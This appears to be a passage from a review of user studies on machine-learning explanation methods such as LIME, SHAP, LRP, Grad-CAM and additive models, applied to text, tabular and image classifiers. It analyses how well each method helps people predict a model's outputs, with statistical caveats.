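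Grad-CAM-Text and the trees, which both use a model's internals, nearly matched LIME on the reviews, so these results don't show that black-box methods are better than methods that use internals. The weak results came from LRP and DeepLIFT. On the abstracts, the single words they highlighted did slightly worse than random phrases.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well because it checks whether removing a word lowers the probability of the predicted class. LRP and DeepLIFT start from the raw score for one class, before the network compares the classes. Suppose the word "product" adds 2 to the raw scores for both "positive" and "negative". Neither probability changes, so LIME gives the word a coefficient near zero, but LRP could still list it as evidence for either class. This can't fully explain LIME's results, because Grad-CAM-Text also starts from the raw score.

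A high score on this task shows that the evidence is typical of the predicted class, but not that it reveals how the network works. An explainer that only listed words typical of the network's answer would score well, even on misclassified texts, because the task rewards this kind of leakage. The tree method already works partly this way, since it sorts phrases by the class they usually go with.

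The network labelled a physics abstract about logic circuits as computer science. LIME's top three words were "paper", "Logic" and "circuits". Most readers would guess computer science from "Logic" and "circuits", so LIME would gain a point. Arguably, "paper" is the most informative word about the network, since it could appear in an abstract from any field and shouldn't count towards one of them, but it adds nothing to LIME's score.

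Low scores are more informative than high ones because, when an accurate network is confident and right, the words behind its answer should usually relate to the class. People who saw LRP's single words for correctly classified reviews scored only .26, and showing phrases instead raised this to .45. Either LRP often chose poor evidence or its words meant little without their neighbours. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that anyone using LRP or DeepLIFT on text should show the surrounding words too.

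They say this task is for justifying predictions and never claim that it measures insight into the model. They designed a different task to reveal the model's behaviour.

An earlier experiment used a similar guessing task but left the text visible. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output from a text with the most relevant words highlighted. The results correlated moderately with automatic measures of explanation quality, and various other factors also affected people's judgements. Showing the text makes the task more realistic, but it also lets people classify the text themselves and ignore the highlights.

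### Spotting the worse network

For the task designed to reveal the model's behaviour, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to choose between a good network and a worse one. The gap in quality was moderate. The worse networks had F1 scores of 0.81 on reviews and 0.85 on abstracts, about nine points below the good ones.

On the reviews, no explainer clearly helped. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, at .07, LIME scored −.02, and both kinds of random evidence scored .02. The differences were not statistically significant.

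The raters also barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, was about .05 for this task, compared with .27 for guessing the class of a review. If an explanation had clearly shown which network was worse, the three people who saw it should have tended to pick the same one.

Despite that result, the explanations may have contained useful information. The better review network needed eight passes through the data, and the worse one had stopped training after one. The worse network may have had no single flaw that a reader could notice in one review. The flaw in the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues used to promote LIME was much easier to notice, because seeing the word "Posting" was enough to raise suspicion.

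The worse network for abstracts had a more recognisable fault because it had learned each field from one narrow topic. Here the phrase version of LRP scored .12 and LIME scored .03, while random words and phrases scored −.11 and −.12. On abstracts that both networks classified correctly, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored .24 and .22, and LIME scored .02.

The single-word version of LRP scored −.01 on the same abstracts, about the same as LIME, so most of LRP's advantage may come from showing phrases rather than from reading the network's internals. DeepLIFT's single words did better, at .13. Each of these scores comes from only 50 answers, so the ranking is shaky. When both networks were wrong, no explainer scored above .03.

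People also judged explanations by their appearance. When two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more evidence. This lowered the decision trees' scores, because the tree for the better network usually used only a few phrases, which made its list shorter. The trees scored −.13 on the abstracts, which means people more often picked the wrong network. Some participants also said they marked down oddly cut phrases, such as one that joined the end of one sentence to "In this paper, we". A repeat of this task should show the same number of phrases for both networks and cut them at sensible places.

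### Classifying texts that confused the network

The third task used texts that the network classified with less than 70% confidence. People saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and three pieces of evidence for that class and three against it. They then guessed the true class without seeing the text.

The network was wrong about half of these texts, so a person who confidently accepted all its answers would average zero. Most explainers stayed close to that:

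| Explainer | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, phrases | .08 | .17 |
| Decision trees | .10 | −.11 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | .05 | .06 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | .05 | .02 |
| LIME | .02 | −.02 |
| Random words | .05 | .01 |
| Random phrases | −.01 | .02 |

The phrase version of LRP did best overall, but it stood out only on the abstracts; on the reviews, it was .03 ahead of random words. With every explainer, people did well when the network was right and badly when it was wrong, so the explanations rarely led them to overrule it when they should have.

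A successful case shows why LRP's result is hard to interpret. The network gave an abstract a 48% probability of being physics and a 7% probability of being computer science, the true class. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". These phrases come from machine learning, so the participant confidently chose computer science. The explanation helped by showing the participant part of an abstract that was otherwise hidden. Anyone who read the whole abstract could have noticed the same phrases, but the experiment had no group that read it.

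LRP's advantage may come partly from showing phrases, which reveal more of the text than single words. That can't fully explain it, because DeepLIFT's phrases and random phrases revealed about as much text as LRP's but scored only .02 on the abstracts.

LIME's single words could mislead people here. In a review of kitchen tongs, its top evidence that the review was positive was the word "comfortably", but the customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that LIME finds convincing evidence on both sides, which can leave people undecided. Evidence for both sides helped in the guessing task but may have been a handicap in this one.

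All these results come from a type of classifier that was already simple in 2019. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass a text through many layers in which each word's numbers depend on the words around it. They don't have the phrase-detecting filters that Grad-CAM-Text and the extracted trees rely on, so both methods would need a redesign to explain them. LIME would still run, but its ranking against the other explainers could change.

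### Predicting the output for new texts

In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) asked people to study some explanations and then predict the model's output for new texts, a task that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni didn't include. However, they tested neither LIME nor a model-specific explainer. Their model was a filter for chocolate bar reviews, meant to accept reviews about the product and flag reviews about something else.

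The 241 participants, all from one university, went through Hase and Bansal's two rounds of study and testing, with 20 reviews to study and 10 to predict. They saw explanations only in the second round of study. One group saw which common chocolate-bar terms appeared in each review, and another saw the five most influential words according to SHAP. A third group read explanations by the language model GPT-3, which was given the filter's purpose and decision but had no access to the filter itself. Afterwards, everyone ranked the three kinds of explanation by usefulness.

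| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| SHAP | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 | 1.7 |

None of the explanations helped. Based on the published spread of individual results, the 95% margin of error on each change is roughly 3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Accuracy in the common-terms group fell by slightly more than its margin, but that group started with the highest accuracy. Some of its early lead may have been due to chance, which would explain part of the drop.

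The filter's job was easy to guess, so the explanations could add little. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that some people kept giving their own judgement despite several reminders to predict the filter's. The researchers balanced normal and flagged reviews, but not the filter's correct and incorrect decisions. Hase and Bansal balanced both and also found no clear benefit from explanations on text.

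The rankings show that asking people what they find useful can be misleading. People preferred GPT-3's explanations to SHAP's, even though GPT-3's contained no information about the filter beyond its decision and so worked almost like a control. They liked the list of common terms best, although it was the only kind of explanation followed by a noticeable fall in accuracy.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a harder test for text classifiers in response to a run of earlier negative results. Participants can change a text and immediately see how the model's prediction and explanation change. They also have to edit texts to lower the model's confidence in its predicted class.

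Asking people to edit a text to lower the model's confidence is a useful test even when the class is obvious. Anyone can see that a review is about chocolate without knowing which words to change to lower a filter's confidence. Measuring confidence also gives partial credit, since an edit that lowers it from 95% to 60% shows some understanding even if the class stays the same. But people can learn a lot just by trying out changes, so a group without explanations would need the same access to the model.

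### Speed, satisfaction and trust

Some user studies of text explanations don't measure how well people understand the classifier. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) measured response time, satisfaction and trust. They considered measuring people's mental models of the classifier but decided that such measures depend too much on context to compare explainers.

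In one study, 42 participants read film reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. The explanations came from LIME, Anchors and two surrogate models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, each fitted to the whole classifier. All four methods are model-agnostic, so the study provides no comparison with model-specific explainers, which use a classifier's internals. Anchors reduced response times the most. A quick answer shows that the hint helped someone judge the review, but not whether they could predict the classifier's output.

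On the other measures, people clearly preferred the surrogates:

| Explanation | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression surrogate | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree surrogate | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

LIME came last for satisfaction and nearly last for trust, but it did well on an automatic test of faithfulness. When Cesarini and colleagues changed words in a review, the changes in the classifier's output correlated at .92 with LIME's scores for those words. Participants' comments suggest that they trusted explanations whose words sounded right for a film review. As with the newsgroup classifier, an accurate explainer can lose trust by reporting words that don't.

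The classifier was also easy for the logistic regression to approximate, because both were linear models and the classifier only counted words. The two agreed on 99% of reviews. A transformer would be much harder to approximate, and people's trust in the surrogate might then be misplaced.

### Explanations of language models

Language models can write their own explanations, a newer alternative to feature attributions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compares the two on question answering. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than people, predicted the answers of three small open models.

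Each of the 1,204 tests used two questions about the same Wikipedia passage. The judge saw the first question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The attributions came from MExGen, a method that changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the answer. The researchers turned its results into sentences, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a particular line of the passage.

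The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge predicted the exact answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
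| Attribution rewritten in more fluent English | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Whole sentences were much more helpful than single words, which were nearly useless. This fits the advantage of phrases over words for LRP. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama, the most influential sentence added 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen one added only 4.5.

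But much of the benefit probably came from learning about the passage rather than the model. The published prompt for the judge doesn't include the passage, so any sentence quoted from the passage gives the judge facts that a person reading it wouldn't need from an explanation. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the judge guessed 1890. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage referred only to an Office of Western Medicine, and with that reasoning the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

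The researchers tested this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

The results also depend on the judge. Adding the most influential word to the most influential sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, even though the judge still had the sentence. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini as the judge, the sentence alone added only 3.9 points, although step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. The two judges made exactly the same prediction from the sentence explanations in only 29% of cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* leaves open how closely such judges match people, and so much disagreement between judges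 is a good reason to test explanation formats with people before choosing one.

The comparison also doesn't show whether explanations based on a language model's internals would help, because all its attributions came from changing the input and observing the output, as LIME does. The researchers left out methods that use gradients or attention, partly because these had no standard versions for models that generate text.

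## Which explanations help people understand models of tabular data?

The bank's classifier works on tabular data, where every application has the same columns. This should make its explanations easier to learn from than highlighted words, because what an officer learns about income from one application is useful for the next, while a word from one review may never come up again. Hase and Bansal reported a clear benefit from LIME on tabular data but not on text. However, they didn't test an explainer like TreeSHAP that uses the internals of an existing model, and the other main experiments on tabular data don't fill that gap. The fraud-analyst study used both kinds of explainer on one model but didn't ask people to predict the model's output.

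### Five explanations, two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. Ten of them took a second test with different data and a different explanation. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained. Some tests used excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network had labelled positive or negative. Others used census records, and a second network predicted from these whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

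Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME showed five features with their weights, the formula's intercept and the predicted probability.
- Anchors showed its if-then rule.
- Decision Boundary showed a short series of edits that changed the prediction, with the network's score after each one.
- The prototype model showed the stored example closest to the input, and up to six features that mattered most to the match.
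- A composite display combined the other four.

In the prototype model, a network g turns each input x into a list of numbers, and the model compares this list with its stored prototypes. The score for a class depends only on the class's nearest prototype p:

score = exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

An input that matches a prototype exactly scores 1. The score drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2. The model predicts the class with the highest score, so the prototype that people see is the one that determined the prediction.

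On each dataset, LIME, Anchors and Decision Boundary explained the same network. The prototype model explained only its own predictions. The composite display explained the original network, and its prototypes reused that network's internal layers.

### How strong is the evidence for LIME?

People took a forward test and a counterfactual test, each once without explanations and once with them. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

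| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Prototype model | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
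| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Without explanations, people predicted the network's output correctly about 71% of the time on the income data and 63% on the reviews. The only statistically significant changes in accuracy were LIME's on the income data (p = .014) and the prototype model's on the counterfactual test (p = .032).

LIME's significant gain over no explanation doesn't show that it is better than Anchors. On the income data, the two differ by 11.25 − 5.01 = 6.24 points. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for this difference is √(8.83² + 8.58²), or about 12.3 points, so LIME could be 18 points better than Anchors or 6 points worse.

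The same calculation weakens the claim that LIME works on tables but not on text, because LIME's two gains differ by 10.26 points, with a margin of about 13. There is a plausible reason for a real difference, though. Someone who has studied 16 explained records from the income data will already have seen most of the columns several times, whereas a changed review can contain words that LIME never weighted. In one counterfactual question, the changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and altered two other words, and the network switched from positive to negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all five words it listed, so a reader would have expected no change, and it had no weight for "teary" because that word wasn't in the original. The Anchors rule was "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once the word was gone. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people saw explanations.

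Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons, one for each pairing of dataset and explanation method. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of .014 or lower would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%.

The small number of people is a bigger worry than the number of responses. There were 39 tests for ten combinations of data and explanation, or about four per combination. Hase and Bansal correctly resampled people as well as questions to calculate the margins, but resampling so few people tends to make the margins too narrow.

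Practice is a less likely explanation for LIME's result. Everyone took each test twice, so practice should have raised accuracy with every explanation. But on the income data, accuracy rose by only 0.33 points with the composite display and 1.68 points with the prototype model. Practice therefore added little, unless those two explanations confused people enough to cancel out its benefit. LIME probably helped people predict the income network's outputs, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

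The composite result is odd because the composite display included LIME's weights. Perhaps people couldn't find the useful part among four explanations, but the estimate of the composite's gain is also too imprecise to tell whether it differs from LIME's.

### Why the prototype model's result is harder to use

The prototype model's explanations raised people's accuracy on the counterfactual test but not on the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input, as they could in the counterfactual test.

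People who saw prototypes were also predicting the outputs of a different classifier from the one that LIME explained. Each person served as their own baseline, which removes some of the difference in how easy the two classifiers were to predict. But people may have had more room to improve at predicting one of the classifiers, or one classifier's behaviour may have been easier to explain.

On the income data, users rated prototypes 4.20 out of 7 for showing why the system reached its answer, the lowest of the five explanation methods. LIME got the highest rating, 5.36. Ratings were a poor guide to whether individual answers were correct. An increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in counterfactual accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

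### LIME against SHAP on one network

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP on the same neural network, which sorted Boston housing data into low, medium and high prices. The participants had experience of machine learning or data science, and 24 used LIME while 22 used SHAP. The study used KernelSHAP, a form of SHAP that, like LIME, does not use the network's internals.

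The comparison is still relevant to TreeSHAP, which can produce the same numbers as KernelSHAP for the same model. If people learned much more from Shapley values than from LIME's coefficients, this experiment could have detected it.

In a trial run, people relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the five features F1 to F5. In the main study, people looked at three examples with explanations and then answered questions about two new examples that had no explanations. Correct answers earned 2 points, wrong answers lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0.

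The first set of questions asked how the features influenced the low-price class. SHAP users averaged 13.73 points and LIME users 11.42, a difference that wasn't significant (p = .12). Jalali and colleagues conclude that the two are equally comprehensible, but the data don't support that, because the 95% interval for SHAP's advantage, calculated from their test statistic, runs from about −0.7 to +5.3 points. SHAP did significantly better on the example that the network had classified confidently, but wasn't ahead on the one near the boundary between classes.

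In the second set, people predicted the network's output for two homes that it had misclassified, so anyone who judged the price correctly would get the prediction wrong. LIME users were right in 20 of 48 answers (42%) and SHAP users in 15 of 44 (34%). Random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time, so neither group showed much ability to predict the network's mistakes after three examples.

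People then repeated the task with more explained examples, including homes the network had misclassified and others close to the boundary between classes. Correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 (65%) with LIME and 23 of 44 (52%) with SHAP. LIME users had a significantly higher total score than SHAP users (p = .029), but that score also included credit for identifying the home's true price class and for answering simpler questions about individual features. When Jalali and colleagues compared only the numbers of right, wrong and "don't know" predictions, the difference between the explainers wasn't significant (p = .203).

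The improvement may be partly due to repetition, since people answered the same questions about the same two homes. Still, the extra examples are a sensible idea, because three correctly classified homes give people little chance to learn where a network makes mistakes.

Participants' comments point to differences in how the two tools present their results. LIME's software divides numeric columns into ranges, so a bar might carry the label "F1 < 0.26". People found this useful because it gave them a threshold to apply to new homes, while SHAP users struggled to find one. By default, the software splits the ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so a threshold of 0.26 may reflect how the homes are distributed more than where the network's output changes. Some LIME users were confused when two low-price homes had different ranges for the same feature.

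SHAP users had trouble with the scale of the charts. The software stretched the bars to fill each chart, so a small contribution in one could look as large as a big one in another. The bank could fix the scale without changing explainers.

### Six charts, one set of numbers

LIME seems to have come first in a much larger experiment. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning, explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. Each person saw the same seven scenarios in one of six displays. The model, a tree ensemble built with the widely used program LightGBM, was the same for all six groups.

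| Display | Does the method read the model's internals? | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Depends on the version | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | Depends on the version | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Yes, it traces the trees' paths | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | No | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
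| Anchors | No | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The top four rows compare ways of drawing an explanation and don't test the explainers' calculations, so they don't show that LIME works better than explainers that use the model's internals. Kaufman and colleagues wanted to study visual design, so they gave every display the same contribution values and the same order of features, with SHAP's order as the default. The "LIME" group saw LIME's style of chart without LIME's own estimates of which features mattered.

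The comprehension score is also narrower than its name suggests. With the explanation in front of them, people answered three kinds of question: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. LIME's chart shows the predicted probabilities as bars, so people could read the first answer from it. LIME users scored 41.2 points, of which 27.8 came from the third kind of question, which they could answer directly from the colours and directions of the bars.

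Those questions put ceteris-paribus profiles at a disadvantage. These plots show how the model's output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the patient with fever and cough, the cough plot would show a score of 80 with a cough and 0 without one, which is what a doctor needs to predict the effect of curing the cough. A SHAP chart would show 30. On a counterfactual test, the profiles might have come first instead of second to last. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that other questions might have better captured what people learned from the profiles.

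"Comprehension" also means different things in different experiments. Jalali and colleagues asked people about new homes shown without explanations, while Kaufman and colleagues asked about explanations that people could see. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) argues that such differences make it very difficult to compare explanation systems systematically, and that uncontrolled confounders can make the results impossible to replicate.

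People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. This was reasonable, because the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In one scenario, a man and a woman with otherwise identical features got different recommendations. Once Kaufman and colleagues accounted for how biased people thought the model was, comprehension no longer predicted trust.

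In follow-up controlled experiments, adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. In another experiment, replacing the model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44. But people trusted an unfair model slightly more when a busier display made its bias less obvious. A bank that chose its display by how much customers trusted the model could therefore choose the one that made bias hardest to see.

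### Additive models against SHAP

The bank could also replace its tree ensemble with a generalised additive model, or GAM. This kind of self-explaining model adds up one curve per feature:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(age) + f₃(past defaults) + …

To predict the effect of a change in income, an officer only has to compare two points on the income curve, because the other features don't affect the answer. With a tree ensemble, the effect of income can depend on everything else in the application, so no single curve can show it exactly.

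Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, compared a GAM with SHAP explanations of a LightGBM model. They would have preferred to apply SHAP to the GAM itself, but computing the values took too long. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.907 and 0.904. The researchers used SHAP's fast routine for LightGBM, so the study compares a self-explaining model with a model-specific explainer. They left out LIME because it explains only single predictions.

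In a survey of 197 data scientists, GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly, felt more confident that they understood them, and found the work less demanding. Kaur and colleagues take this as evidence that GAM explanations are easier to understand.

However, the questions tested whether people could read the charts. For example, participants had to name the third most important feature "according to the explanation system". Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people answered about as accurately as those with real charts, so a person can evidently do well on this test while learning something false about the model.

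The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people in any group explicitly mentioned suspicions, and participants on average still considered the model ready to use. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in the explanations of single predictions.

Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists use one of the tools on census data in which the researchers had planted six problems. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which caused a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything suspicious. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One person saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because the chart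 showed it so clearly.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of machine learning for public policy, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about self-explaining models. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and interpretable models were not more explainable. They suggest that interpretable models have their own weaknesses and that extra information may confuse people. Because the study compared different models, its results, like those for the GAM, can't isolate the effect of an explainer.

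These findings don't refute Rudin's argument for self-explaining models, which is partly that post hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the model they describe. A GAM's curves avoid this problem because they are the model's actual calculation.

### When rules work better than weights

LIME and TreeSHAP both give people a list of numbers, while Anchors gives them a rule. Earlier experiments had conflicting results about which format is better. Ribeiro and colleagues found that Anchors helped people make more precise predictions with less effort, while Hase and Bansal's estimates favoured LIME on tabular data. The difference may be partly because Hase and Bansal made people answer every question, including those where a rule didn't apply.

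Rawshan and colleagues compared the two formats on the same neural network for each dataset, one for wine quality and one for mushrooms. The weights and the decision trees were surrogates for the whole network, so the study didn't test LIME against Anchors. The table shows the comparisons where they reported a clear difference.

| Task | Data | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
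| Predict the output, explanation hidden | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Change the output by editing one attribute | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Rules did better on the mushroom data, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. Weights did better on the wine data, where simple sums described the network well. So the bank can't assume a format will work equally well for every model.

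Interviews suggest why people remembered weights more easily. Some participants multiplied each value by its weight and added the results, but others ignored the exact numbers, remembered which attributes counted for or against a class, and looked for unusually high or low values. That shortcut still works when the explanation is out of sight. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the right attribute and threshold at every step, and some people mixed up the thresholds.

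Editing was harder with either format. Rawshan and colleagues fitted a simulation of human reasoning to each participant's answers, which suggested that people with rules just repeated an earlier edit in about 43% of trials. In the simulation, larger edits succeeded more often than those that barely crossed the surrogate's threshold, because the network's threshold was often different. An applicant who follows a surrogate's advice exactly could likewise fall just short of approval.

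Knowledge of the subject can also distract people from explanations of a model. For *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations of one mushroom classifier. The interviewers asked what people could learn from each chart about telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The mushroom experts all replied that this depends on the species, and some ignored the charts and talked about fungi instead. Even correct answers about mushrooms might not show whether the experts understood the classifier.

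Loan officers are likely to do the same with loans. Renaming the columns, as Jalali and colleagues did, would prevent this, but it would also stop officers from using experience they draw on at work. Keeping the real names and balancing the test questions seems the better compromise.

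## Which explanations help people understand image classifiers?

In a large experiment on image classifiers, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of two classifiers but not a third. The best heatmap method varied between classifiers, and explainers that used the network's internals had no consistent advantage. The experiment didn't include LIME. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with Grad-CAM on one network, and Grad-CAM did slightly better.

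### Six heatmaps, three classifiers

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested a separate group of about 30 on each combination of classifier and explanation, with the explanations hidden during the tests. The three classifiers posed different problems:

- One sorted huskies from wolves by the background, so people had to discover a bias.
- One sorted leaves from two plant families that have no obvious difference in overall shape, so people had to find a subtler clue, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
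- One was a general image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, so people had to work out when it would make a mistake.

Five of the six explainers use the network's gradients. The sixth, occlusion, is model-agnostic, and here it covered one square of the image at a time, each a tenth as wide as the image.

The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's output, averaged over the three short tests. An asterisk marks an explainer whose users did significantly better than people without explanations.

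| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

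On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's Utility score (accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them) was 1.34, compared with 1.22 for occlusion and 1.20 for SmoothGrad. On the leaves, plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored 1.13 and integrated gradients scored 1.11. None of the explainers significantly helped people with the foxes.

The ranking of the explanation methods changes from one classifier to the next. Plain gradients were nearly tied for last on the husky and wolf classifier but came second on the leaf classifier. Grad-CAM came first on huskies and wolves, tied for fourth on leaves, and came last on foxes.

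Most of these differences are too small to rank the explainers with confidence, since groups of 30 can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 12 points. Grad-CAM's 7.5-point lead over occlusion on the huskies and wolves, for example, could be due to chance. The asterisks can also mislead, because on the leaves integrated gradients has one at 83.4%, while Grad-CAM and occlusion, both at 82.6%, narrowly miss getting one.

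Grad-CAM's 17-point lead over plain gradients is harder to dismiss. Both methods use the network's gradients, so choosing between two model-specific explainers mattered more here than choosing between Grad-CAM and a black-box method.

### Coarse maps and fine maps

Colin and colleagues suspect that the best explainer depends on the size of the feature the classifier uses. Plain gradients can change sharply from one pixel to the next, which breaks a large feature, such as the background of a photograph, into scattered specks. A viewer may not realise that the specks together mark the background. SmoothGrad averages out these changes, while Grad-CAM and occlusion already produce broad patches.

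The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins or edges. The fine detail in plain gradients is useful here, while a broad patch covers too much of the leaf to single out a vein.

This would explain why Grad-CAM and occlusion both did well on the first classifier and lost their lead on the second, even though only Grad-CAM uses the network's internals. But the researchers proposed the idea after seeing the results, and their evidence comes from only two classifiers. A better test would keep the explainer the same and vary only the level of detail, for example by running occlusion with large and small squares on both classifiers.

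If the idea is right, LIME should behave much like occlusion, because the image patches it greys out are usually much larger than a vein. It would then do well at exposing a classifier that relies on the background, but less well on the leaves. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME in 2016 by using it to expose a classifier that relied on the background.

### When people know where but not what

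Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed to help people with the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the network's decision, but not which features of those parts it uses. This matters little for the huskies and wolves, because a viewer who sees the snow highlighted can guess that the network relies on it. But if a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to pointed ears, broad ears or something else.

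To check this, the researchers cut out the regions that each explainer highlighted in the two classes and estimated how similar those regions would look to a person. The similarity scores were 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves. The researchers suggest that heatmaps may stop helping once the similarity passes a certain level.

A simple similarity cut-off doesn't explain the leaf results. The regions that integrated gradients highlighted on the leaves had a similarity of 0.411, as high as any of the fox scores, yet integrated gradients significantly helped people. Similarity may still matter, but it can't be the only reason. Another possible reason is that the network's mistakes on foxes follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples.

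An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), similarly found that LRP heatmaps helped people learn about some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images.

Even a question about location can be too hard to answer from a heatmap. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with networks that could rely on either a picture or the caption printed on it. Fifty crowdworkers saw heatmaps for four images at a time and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each person did six of these tasks, so the margin of error is about 6 points and the heatmaps may have helped slightly. But people were about as likely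 to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

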